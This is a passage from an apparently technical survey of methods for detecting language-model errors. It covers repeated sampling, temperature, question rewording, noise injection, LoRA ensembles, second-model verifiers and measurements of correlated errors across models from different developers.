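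Bahuguna has likewise narrowed an earlier claim that confidence does not track correctness. With all the questions pooled, models preferred their chosen answer by a larger margin when it was right. Within one question, the margin did not distinguish right samples from wrong ones. Confidence could therefore help find riskier questions, but not pick the best sample for a given question.

Other signals from the same model were not clearly better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, Ding found that agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), although the differences could easily be due to chance. In a simulation, stopping once the samples reached a consensus also saved computation, reducing the average number of samples from 50 to about 20 without increasing the error rate.

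The reply about scope is fair to the original claim, but it does not help a user who sees ten matching answers and cannot tell whether they are all wrong, as in the Sydney example. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking a small sample of questions with known answers before relying on agreement in a new subject. They also recommend reporting the error rate among answers that pass the agreement test.

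## Can variety be restored within a single model?

A model that answers "Sydney" in all ten samples might answer "Canberra" if the sampling settings, the question or the network itself were slightly different. Researchers have tried changing each of these to get some of an ensemble's variety without training several large models.

Drawing more samples from the same model improves error detection only slightly. Hamidieh and colleagues used the spread of a single model's answers to detect errors on TriviaQA. For five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, going from 5 samples to 20 raised the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.06.

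### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature costs nothing and needs only black-box access, as long as the provider lets users change the setting. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 0.99 and Canberra 0.01. At temperature 1, ten samples have about a 10% chance of including Canberra. At temperature 2, Canberra's probability rises to about 0.09, and that chance rises to about 62%.

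But a higher temperature also makes right answers look doubtful, because it has the same effect on a model that gives Canberra 0.99 and Sydney 0.01. If each question has only two possible answers, each one token long, temperature never changes which of two questions has the higher entropy. It can only make an existing difference easier to see in a small sample. At temperature 1, ten samples nearly always agree whether the top answer has a probability of 0.99 or 0.999. At temperature 2, they include both answers 62% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second.

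In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that raising the temperature above their starting value of 0.7 reduced calibration error, but choosing temperatures at random did not help. However, better calibration does not guarantee better error detection.

The benefit for error detection also seems to level off as temperature rises. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) found that AUROC on GSM8K maths problems stopped improving between temperatures of 0.8 and 1.

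### Rewording the question

SPUQ also changes the question. One of its examples is "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is older, so the answer is yes, but GPT-3 gave "No" a probability of 92%. Repeating the question would mostly have produced the same error. When the question was reworded four ways, GPT-3 answered "Yes" twice and "No" twice, each time with a probability of at least 83%, so its answer depended on the wording even though its confidence stayed high.

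The confidence score is a weighted average of how well the answers to the rewordings match the original answer:

c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Here y₀ is the original answer, yᵢ is the answer to rewording i, and s is the similarity between the two. The weight wᵢ is the similarity of rewording i to the original question, so a less similar rewording counts for less. In the Jay-Z example, two of the four answers match, and the confidence is about 0.5.

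Gao and colleagues tested five models from OpenAI and Google on four sets of questions. On average, SPUQ roughly halved the calibration error compared with earlier methods, including plain repeated sampling. A single extra query produces all the rewordings, and about five gave most of the benefit. But SPUQ also raised the temperature, so rewording does not account for all of the improvement. SPUQ also needs some questions with known answers to choose its settings, and Gao and colleagues used 30 for each test.

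*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of rewording a question from that of other changes. The method writes three rewordings of each question, discarding any that are too similar to the original or too different from it. It then samples eight answers to each rewording and computes semantic entropy over all 24. It also groups the answers more carefully, by combining exact matches, similarity of meaning and entailment. The table shows the AUROC with and without each change, on 500 questions from each dataset. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The models saw these passages only in the first two rows.

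| Test | Semantic entropy | With rewording | With better grouping | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD with passage, Llama3-8B | 0.614 | 0.547 | 0.730 | 0.711 |
| SQuAD with passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.533 | 0.575 | 0.706 | 0.705 |
| SQuAD without passage, Llama3-8B | 0.766 | 0.751 | 0.801 | 0.806 |
| SQuAD without passage, Qwen3-14B | 0.669 | 0.633 | 0.701 | 0.754 |
| TriviaQA, Llama3-8B | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
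| TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B | 0.817 | 0.829 | 0.833 | 0.887 |

Rewording alone helped in three tests and hurt in the other three, while better grouping helped in all six. With better grouping, rewording added about 0.05 for Qwen3-14B on the two tests without a passage, and almost nothing or less elsewhere. One possible reason is that reworded questions lead to differently phrased answers, which a crude grouping method may mistake for different meanings.

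A milder change is to keep the question unchanged and shuffle the worked examples before it. When Liu and colleagues tried this with Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC rose by 0.014 on common-sense questions and 0.009 on TriviaQA, and fell by 0.004 on GSM8K.

Rewording can expose an error that depends on how the question is phrased. It is unlikely to expose the Sydney error, because "Which city is Australia's capital?" prompts the same misconception. In the finance test by Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, nearly half of all wrong answers persisted through every rewording, translation and other change.

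The dispute over labels also covers rewording. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) and Gao and colleagues link rewording to epistemic uncertainty, while Liu and colleagues link it to aleatoric uncertainty.

### Noise inside the network

Liu and colleagues change the network instead of the question. Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes its results to the next layer. The method works as follows:

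1. For each sample, draw a list of small random numbers between 0 and a chosen maximum, such as 0.07.
2. Add these numbers to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers, and keep the same numbers for the whole answer.
3. Generate the answer by ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.5.
4. Repeat with new random numbers for each of ten samples, and compute the entropy of the answers.

Adding a fixed number to an activation has approximately the same effect as changing one of the network's weights. Each sample therefore comes from a slightly different network, as in Monte Carlo dropout, but this method also works on models trained without dropout. All the selected layers receive the same noise because independent noise in different layers could cancel out.

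The method needs no training and little extra computation, since the software can generate the differently perturbed answers in parallel. But it needs white-box access and some questions with known answers to choose the amount of noise.

Liu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 so that only the noise could change the answers. On GSM8K, Llama-2-7B's answers varied more when the most common answer was wrong. The entropy from noise alone had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from sampling alone, so the two signals partly overlap.

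Liu and colleagues then compared sampling with and without noise on six models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Adding noise raised AUROC in all 18 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 0.046 on GSM8K's maths problems, 0.020 on common-sense questions and 0.011 on TriviaQA. They suggest that the gain is larger for maths because small disturbances build up over a long chain of reasoning. On TriviaQA, which only requires a model to recall a fact, one model gained just 0.0002.

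This pattern suggests that noise mainly exposes fragile calculations. A small disturbance can change an answer that the network scored only slightly above the alternatives, but it is unlikely to change a firmly learned misconception. However, the results count all wrong answers together, so they do not show how many repeated errors the noise exposed.

### Small add-ons to one base model

A more thorough approach is to train several versions of the same model. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on examples of a particular task. Doing this five times produces five models, but storing them takes five times the space. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, avoid this with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on. (Xi Wang is not the Xuezhi Wang of self-consistency.)

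If W* is one of the model's original tables of weights, member m of the ensemble uses

Wₘ = W* + α Bₘ Aₘ

where α is a fixed number, Bₘ is a tall, narrow table and Aₘ is a short, wide one. A table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million numbers. If Bₘ has 8 columns and Aₘ has 8 rows, they contain only 80,000 between them. The add-on for a model with 13 billion parameters takes up 30 megabytes, compared with 25 gigabytes for the model itself. Five members therefore need hardly more storage than one, although each still has to compute its own prediction.

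Wang and colleagues trained five-member ensembles on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The ensembles were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single fine-tuned model, and they gained much more than Monte Carlo dropout did. But they could still be badly overconfident. An ensemble answered 83% of common-sense questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.06, but only 41% of science and maths questions, with a calibration error of 0.40.

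Wang and colleagues also tested whether the ensembles could detect questions from a subject outside their fine-tuning data. In some of these tests, every method had an AUROC of around 0.5 or lower. The models' accuracy on the new questions rose during training, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the ensembles could not distinguish these questions from familiar ones because what the models had learned applied to both.

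All these tests used answer options, not free text. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs* (2024) uses a similar memory-saving ensemble to detect hallucinations. It adds noise during training to make the members more different, then trains a classifier to predict hallucinations from the ensemble's uncertainty. Unlike repeated sampling, the classifier requires examples already labelled as hallucinations or not.

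### Why variants of one model stay alike

*Ex Uno Pluria* (2024) explains that pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, is so expensive that developers usually release only one copy of a model. Fine-tuned variants therefore all start from the same point, whereas the members of a deep ensemble end up in different valleys of the error landscape. The variants inherit everything the model learned in pre-training, including its misconceptions, and brief fine-tuning rarely moves them far.

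*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) calls the shared valley the pre-train basin. Exploring more of the basin could improve an ensemble, but members that left it lost the benefits of pre-training and made the ensemble worse. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) describes the same trade-off for the language model BERT. Repeated fine-tuning with different random seeds gives only a marginal gain, and adding enough noise to the weights to make the models differ also makes them less accurate.

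Another sign of a shared valley is that averaging the weights of several fine-tuned models can produce one good model, called a model soup. If the models were in different valleys, their average could lie on a ridge between them, where the error is high.

Models with different weights can still behave alike. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) examines 15 add-ons, trained from different random seeds, for a network that predicts brain activity. The add-ons computed nearly the same function, even though their changes to the weights were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.026 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Averaging more than about 12 of them brought no further benefit, but adding a member built on a different base network still improved accuracy.

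Fine-tuning may also change which random choices matter. Wang and colleagues found that the order of the training examples mattered more than the starting weights in LoRA ensembles, while Fort and colleagues found the reverse for networks trained from scratch. A likely reason for the difference is that every Bₘ starts at zero, so all members of a LoRA ensemble initially make the same predictions.

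Separate pre-training produces more variety than repeated fine-tuning. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) reports that it also makes better ensembles when there are few examples of the new task. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tests this on reward models, which are language models trained to score replies by how much people would like them. Five separately pre-trained models at each of three sizes made more diverse ensembles than models that differed only in fine-tuning, and these ensembles worked better on unfamiliar replies. But their members still had many errors in common, and all gave high scores to many bad replies from models that had learned to exploit the scoring.

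### Would larger models disagree less anyway?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, argues that disagreement between networks may shrink as they grow, even if they are trained separately. The argument begins with groups of networks, each of which averages its members' predictions. Suppose each network is certain of its answer, and that answer is equally likely to be A or B. With many groups, the expected disagreement between them is 1 bit if each contains one network, 0.5 bits for two networks, 0.22 for four and 0.08 for ten, because larger groups all approach the same 50/50 average. Kirsch calls this loss of disagreement epistemic uncertainty collapse.

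The total uncertainty in this example is always 1 bit. What disappears from the disagreement between groups reappears as uncertainty within each group:

disagreement among all networks = disagreement between groups + average disagreement within a group

Kirsch then proposes that one large network may act like such a group, because it averages the outputs of many internal parts. If so, two large networks could agree even when their internal parts disagree a lot. That would make an ensemble of large models less informative, but it would not necessarily hurt repeated sampling. In the example with groups of ten, samples from one group would show about 0.92 of the 1 bit.

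The experiments support the collapse more strongly than the explanation:

- Kirsch fitted small networks to four data points. As the groups grew from 1 to 64 networks, they agreed more, even far from the data, where they had little basis for agreement.
- Kirsch divided 24 image classifiers into groups of different sizes and showed them house numbers, which they had not been trained on. With larger groups, disagreement fell and became modestly worse at detecting the unfamiliar pictures. The number of groups also fell, from 24 to 2, which by itself lowers the measured disagreement.
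- In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less but were about equally accurate. Their ability to detect unfamiliar pictures of clothing nevertheless improved slightly.

Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden disagreement by selecting ten sets of weights from one wide network. These smaller networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained ones, but their combined entropy was worse at detecting the clothing pictures than the entropy of the original network. Kirsch calls the results of similar attempts with large image models "mixed but promising".

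Fellaji and Pennerath had reported falling disagreement in larger networks earlier in 2024, which provides some independent confirmation. They found that networks trained on CIFAR-10 became much worse at detecting unfamiliar images, but those trained on digits did not. Neither result establishes why the collapse happens, and Kirsch acknowledges that internal averaging is only one possible explanation. The main experiments used no language models. They also compared networks that differed only in their random seeds, so they provide little evidence about models from different developers, which also differ in training data and design.

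### Noisy copies against other developers' models

Hamidieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of variety directly. For each model, they measure between-model disagreement as

average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and those of the other models

If a model and its noisy copy always answer Sydney, both averages are 1 and the disagreement is 0. If the copy is replaced with another developer's model that always answers Canberra instead, and the similarity of the two answers is 0.2, the disagreement is 0.8. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that near-identical models would make this measure too low.

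In the main experiments, the other models come from different developers. The comparison replaces them with noisy copies of the model under test. Each copy is made by splitting every table of weights into components, leaving the strongest ones unchanged and adding random noise to the rest. This keeps most of what the model has learned while allowing the copies' answers to vary.

Adding the disagreement among noisy copies to the within-model spread sometimes raised the AUROC, but the overall gain was smaller than with models from other developers. This is the most direct evidence that noise cannot fully replace separate models. Liu and colleagues add noise to activations instead of weights and measure the entropy of all the answers together, so this result does not test their exact method. A different kind or amount of noise might narrow the gap.

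### A small second model

If one model cannot supply enough variety, a small second model might, with little extra computation. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) pairs a large image classifier with a much smaller one that was pre-trained separately. In one possible pair, the large network needs 15 billion operations per image and is 84.1% accurate, while the small one needs 1.6 billion and is 79.7% accurate. Adding the small network increases computation by about 11%, compared with 100% for a second large one.

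The pair's score for each possible label is

f = T_large × f_large + T_small × f_small

where f_large and f_small are the two networks' raw scores, before the software turns them into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues choose the two weights on images with known labels. If the small network is useless, its weight can fall to zero. With equal weights, a very small partner could make the pair less accurate than the large network alone.

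With the chosen weights, the pairs almost always had a higher AUROC for detecting errors than the large network alone. AUROC rose by a similar amount when Zhou and colleagues kept the large network's answers and used the pair only to decide how much to trust them. The gain therefore did not come just from the pairs making fewer errors, and a less accurate model can help find a better model's mistakes.

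Zhou and colleagues tested only image classification and list language as an area still to explore. Applying the formula to text would be harder because two language models may divide text into different tokens, in which case their scores do not refer to the same options. Comparing finished answers avoids this problem. Hamidieh and colleagues compared answers from Mistral-7B with those from a second model 43% of its size, and this detected errors on TriviaQA better than repeated sampling from Mistral alone. Larger second models helped more.

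## Do different models catch what repeated samples miss?

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in ten samples out of ten, resampling won't reveal the error, but comparing its answer with a second model's "Canberra" can. Several groups have tested this method with models from other developers and found that it usually exposes some of these errors, though fewer than it would if the models made their mistakes independently.

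### Adding a second model

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, checked answers against both reworded questions and a second model. When they asked GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number, it answered no, because 7 and 13 divide it. The number is in fact prime. Repeated samples gave the same wrong verdict, though one of them named 7 and 19 as the factors. But when the question was "Is the number 3691 prime?", GPT-3.5 answered yes, and so did the second model. The method works as follows:

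1. A language model writes ten rewordings of the question and discards any that change its meaning.
2. The model under test answers each rewording once.
3. A second model, the verifier, answers the original question and each rewording once.
4. A language model compares each question and answer with the original pair. It gives 0 if the two pairs mean the same and 1 if they don't.

The comparison has to include the questions because "No" to "Is 3691 prime?" means the same as "Yes" to "Does 3691 have other factors?" The final score is

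Z = Z_Q + λ(Z_M + Z_QM)

Z_Q is the average for the tested model's answers to the rewordings. Z_M is the average for the verifier's answers to the original question, and Z_QM is the average for its answers to the rewordings. The weight λ is normally 1. In the prime number example, all three averages are 1, so the score is 3, whereas the repeated samples give a score of 0 because they all agree.

The table shows results for GPT-3.5 with a 33-billion-parameter verifier. Every answer in the first two tests was false, and the figures are the share of those answers that each method caught. The figures for the other two tests are AUROCs on sets of 250 open questions each. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts.

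| Test | Repeated samples | Rewordings | Verifier | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 48% | 93% | 94% | 99% |
| US senators | 30% | 97% | 46% | 86% |
| HotpotQA | 0.742 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.870 |
| Natural Questions | 0.705 | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.772 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they look. Every number in the first test was prime, so the right answer was always yes. A model that said yes to every rewording would have caught all the false answers, even if it couldn't tell which numbers are prime. The senator test has the same weakness because the right answer was always no.

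The verifier did badly on the senator questions because it refused to answer many of them, and including it made the combined score worse than rewording alone. Including it helped on HotpotQA and added nothing on Natural Questions. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the verifier a larger weight, λ, worked better on HotpotQA, where it was more accurate than GPT-3.5, and a smaller one worked better on Natural Questions, where GPT-3.5 was competitive with it.

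In *Verify when Uncertain*, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) first estimated how much error detection from repeated samples could improve. For each question, they made a table of how strongly each sampled answer entails each of the others. They then trained a small neural network, on questions with known answers, to predict errors from this table. The network can learn many different functions of the table, so its AUROC approximates the best that any score based on the table could achieve. With three models on TriviaQA and SQuAD, the best existing score was already close to this limit, though which score was best varied. A better formula for the same samples would apparently gain little.

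When the network also received a table comparing the model's samples with a verifier's, its AUROC clearly rose. On TriviaQA this happened even when the tested model was Llama-3-70B and the verifier was weaker. A weighted average did nearly as well as the network:

doubt = (1 − λ)(1 − average similarity within the model) + λ(1 − average similarity to the verifier)

Sampling from a second model, the verifier, for every question takes a lot of computation, so Xue and colleagues use it only in doubtful cases. If the first model's own samples agree closely, the system accepts the answer. If they differ widely, it rejects the answer. In between, it samples the verifier and accepts the answer only if the two models' answers are similar enough. They report that this kept detection performance high with much less computation across three datasets and 20 pairs of models.

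### Two samples from each of five models

Hamidieh and colleagues use other models on every question but keep the number of answers fixed. They add between-model disagreement, measured as in their test with noisy copies, to within-model spread, which is 1 minus the average similarity among the model's own answers. That average appears in both with opposite signs, so it cancels and leaves

total = 1 − average similarity to the other models' answers

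So the total is simply a measure of how much a model's answers differ from everyone else's. Suppose two matching answers have a similarity of 1 and two different ones 0.2. Ignoring chance matches between guesses, the scores would be:

| Case | Spread | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model always says Sydney, the others always say Canberra | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Every model guesses a new birthday each time | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
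| Every model always says Sydney | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total catches both the confident error and the invented birthday. It still misses an error that every model makes.

The main experiments used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. The total was calculated from two samples per model, and the spread from ten samples of the model under test. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the five models. QASPER contains questions about scientific papers, and XSum contains news articles to be summarized in one sentence.

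| Task | Spread | Disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.582 | 0.654 | 0.733 |
| CoQA | 0.659 | 0.774 | 0.800 |
| XSum | 0.603 | 0.527 | 0.707 |
| Natural Questions | 0.676 | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.600 | 0.817 |
| AmbigQA | 0.716 | 0.520 | 0.753 |
| GSM8K | 0.617 | 0.529 | 0.651 |
| QASPER | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.642 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.533 | 0.541 | 0.557 |

The total beat the spread on all nine tasks. Disagreement alone did worse than the spread on six of them, as the birthday case would suggest.

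The gains were only 0.03 on GSM8K and 0.02 on TruthfulQA. On GSM8K, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, the most accurate of the five models, fell from 0.727 to 0.626. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the small gains to the many forms a right answer can take. Models may also share the common misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests, which could help explain the small gain there.

They also tested two commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The spread of GPT-4o's own answers was a weak signal, and the spread of Claude's was barely better than chance.

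The size of the gain is uncertain because each main task had only 100 questions. For TriviaQA, the average gain from ten answers was 0.04 in the paper's main results, 0.09 with a different measure of similarity, and 0.12 in a test that varied the number of samples. In that last test, one answer from each of five models gave an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93, while twenty answers from a single model gave 0.71 to 0.84.

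The practical benefit was also smaller than one would expect from the AUROCs. When the system declined the most doubtful 20% of questions, accuracy on the rest was higher with the total than with spread on HotpotQA (69.2% against 66.2%) and TriviaQA (70.2% against 69.0%), but lower on TruthfulQA (73.0% against 75.0%).

Disagreement detected errors better where the models tended to answer the same questions correctly. Hamidieh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between the overlap in the models' correctly answered questions and the AUROC of disagreement. When models answer different questions correctly, one model's right answer often differs from the others' wrong answers and so looks doubtful. Disagreement is best suited to questions with one right answer, on which models agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong. It is a poor sign of error in news summarization,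 because an article has many acceptable summaries.

### Which answers need a second opinion?

Xue and colleagues' procedure would accept "Sydney" without consulting the verifier, because the samples all agree. Hamidieh and colleagues argue that this skips the cases where a second model is most useful. They pooled their tasks and divided the answers into three equal groups by spread. In the group with the lowest spread, wrong answers had clearly higher between-model disagreement than right ones. The difference was also present in the 5% of answers with the lowest spread, and it shrank as the spread increased.

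Which rule is better depends on how many of a model's errors occur in low-spread answers. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have low spread and 6 of those are wrong, while 20 have medium spread and 10 of those are wrong. Consulting a verifier on the medium group gives a chance to catch one error for every two checks, compared with one for every ten in the low group. If the number of checks must be limited, Xue and colleagues are right to start with the medium group.

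In Ding's audit, about 70% of GPT-4.1's errors on graduate-level science questions had high agreement, so a rule that accepted high-agreement answers unchecked would miss all of these errors. Hamidieh and colleagues did not use the two-stage procedure as a baseline, so their results show what it misses but not which method catches more errors for the same money.

### Reading an answer instead of writing one

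A verifier can also check an answer without producing one of its own. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give it the question and the first model's answer, and record the probability that it assigns to each token of that answer. Their score, cross-model perplexity, is

exp(−(1/T) Σ ln p_v(token t))

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and p_v(token t) is the verifier's probability for token t, given everything before it. If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the perplexity is about 1.2. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10. In one example, Llama-3-8B gave 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War. Qwen2.5-7B assigned that answer a low probability, which flagged it as a likely error. (The right year is 1941.)

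This takes one pass through the verifier, which generates no new text. It requires the verifier's token probabilities but only the text of the first model's answer, so a freely available model could in principle check a commercial chatbot's answers.

Gorbett and Jana tested pairs drawn from seven small models, with one model acting as a verifier for the other. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many school and university subjects, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the entropy of the checked model's own token probabilities. The verifier did not need to be much better than the model it checked. When Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo-3-7B, a model of the same size from another developer, the AUROC was 0.90, while OLMo's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.50.

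The method did less well elsewhere. The next table covers pairs in which the verifier was over 5 percentage points more accurate than the other model. "Verifier's entropy" is the verifier's average uncertainty about the next token as it reads the answer. "Matching answers" means the verifier answers the question itself and the system checks whether the two answers are the same.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
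|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Verifier's entropy | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Matching answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.611 | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.728 |

Semantic entropy, which uses no second model, beat cross-model perplexity on every benchmark except MMLU. Matching answers between models beat semantic entropy on all four benchmarks, by a wide margin on GSM8K. But the GSM8K result overstates the advantage of matching, because one of the verifiers got 90% of the problems right while some of the models it checked got only 24% to 37%. Comparing a weak model's answers with those of a much stronger one is close to grading them with an answer key, and anyone who could run the stronger model would simply use its answer.

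The worst result came when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA. The two models had similar gaps in what they had learned, and their accuracies were one percentage point apart. Cross-model perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy reached 0.85. Perplexity can also be high because the verifier would have worded a correct answer differently.

### Different developers, same mistakes

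All of these methods fail when the second model makes the same mistake as the first. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often that happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. (Elliot Kim is not the Kim of the hallucination audit.) They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong.

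When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

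More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM implies that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both miss. For two models one standard deviation above average, it would be about 74%. Sharing a developer adds only 2 percentage points on HELM. On the Hugging Face questions, it adds 7 points and a shared architecture adds 8, while accuracy matters less.

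In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and reached the same conclusion, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure adjusts for how often the models are right, counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and uses the models' probabilities for all the options. Ding's audit also found errors that models from different providers share.

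Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves. If the answer key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and be marked wrong, which looks like a shared error and would make the figures too high. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so two models with nothing in common could still choose the same wrong answer in more than a third of the cases where both are wrong. This makes no difference to someone using one model to check another, because the check misses any error the two models share, whatever the cause.

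Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading other models. This method overrated models that were less accurate than the one supplying the key, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct.

### How much error do two models share?

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the simplest case, in which two models judge the same claims true or false. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that each model accepts a false claim, and ρ the correlation between their errors. By definition, ρ is the covariance of the errors divided by the product of their standard deviations:

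ρ = (shared error − p₁p₂) / (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)))

Rearranging gives

shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. For two models that are each wrong 10% of the time, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the two square roots multiply to 0.09. If ρ is 0.26, the shared error is 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.09 = 0.033.

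| Error correlation | Both wrong | Share of one model's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues found that errors had an average correlation of 0.36 between two models from the same family and 0.26 between two from different families. They tested 15 models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five sets of claims. They took each model's verdict from its internal state, using simple classifiers trained on labelled claims. The errors were about as strongly correlated when they used the models' text instead.

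Switching to another family should reduce shared error by about a fifth according to the formula, but it fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35 but shared error rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Two of the five families contained only one model each. These two models caused the rise because they were less accurate than average and appeared only in mixed pairs. Without them, shared error with the second type of classifier was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs.

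Accuracy also matters more than correlation. At an error rate of 21%, close to the average for the first type of classifier, a correlation of 0.36 gives a shared error of 10.4%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.7%, while halving both error rates instead reduces it to 4.5%. Swapping a verifier for a less accurate one from another family can therefore increase shared error. Shared error for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to measure it on questions with known answers than to infer it from who developed the models.

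Contradictions can reveal some shared errors even when the correct answers are unknown. If two models both accept "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", they share an error, whichever claim is false. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models' text outputs both accepted were false, and contradictions of this kind were enough to prove that at least 2% to 11% were false. They can't reveal the other errors, because two models that both accept the false claim and reject the true one are consistent.

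### Does it help to add more models?

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, and every pair has an error correlation of zero. If the errors are fully independent, all three models are wrong on one question in eight. Now suppose the number of wrong models is always odd, with four equally likely cases: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each model is still wrong half the time and the pairwise correlations are still zero, but all three are wrong on one question in four. If the number of wrong models is always even, again with four equally likely cases, all three are never wrong together.

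*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and directly measures how often 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all fail on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems, or 5.2%, so no method that picks one of their answers, by voting or otherwise, can exceed 94.8% accuracy on the 330. A standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.1%. With 17 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few faulty answer keys would noticeably change the estimate.

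On GPQA Diamond, all the models failed together on 12.7% of the questions when they had to answer in their own words. The multiple-choice version hides many of these shared failures, probably because with so many models and only four options, at least one is likely to guess correctly.

Even when some model has the right answer, it is hard to know which one to believe. In a smaller test with 15 models, the best one got 92.3% of a mixed set of questions right, and choosing a correct model whenever there was one would have given 96.7%. Chen tried several ways of predicting the right model from the question, but they closed almost none of that gap. When GPT-5 mini did the choosing, it picked the best overall model every time. Diversity did help when quality was equal, as groups of models with low error correlation beat groups with high correlation.

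Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, reports on a panel of nine language models that labelled the same 1,000 items. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. Putting that into the formula for the effective number of samples gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

which is where the title comes from. As with Bay and Yearick's figures, this does not mean that a vote of nine judges performs like a vote of two. The raw counts are easier to interpret. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one.

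A benchmark of Colombian law seems to offer the clearest case against voting. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5% right, while a majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

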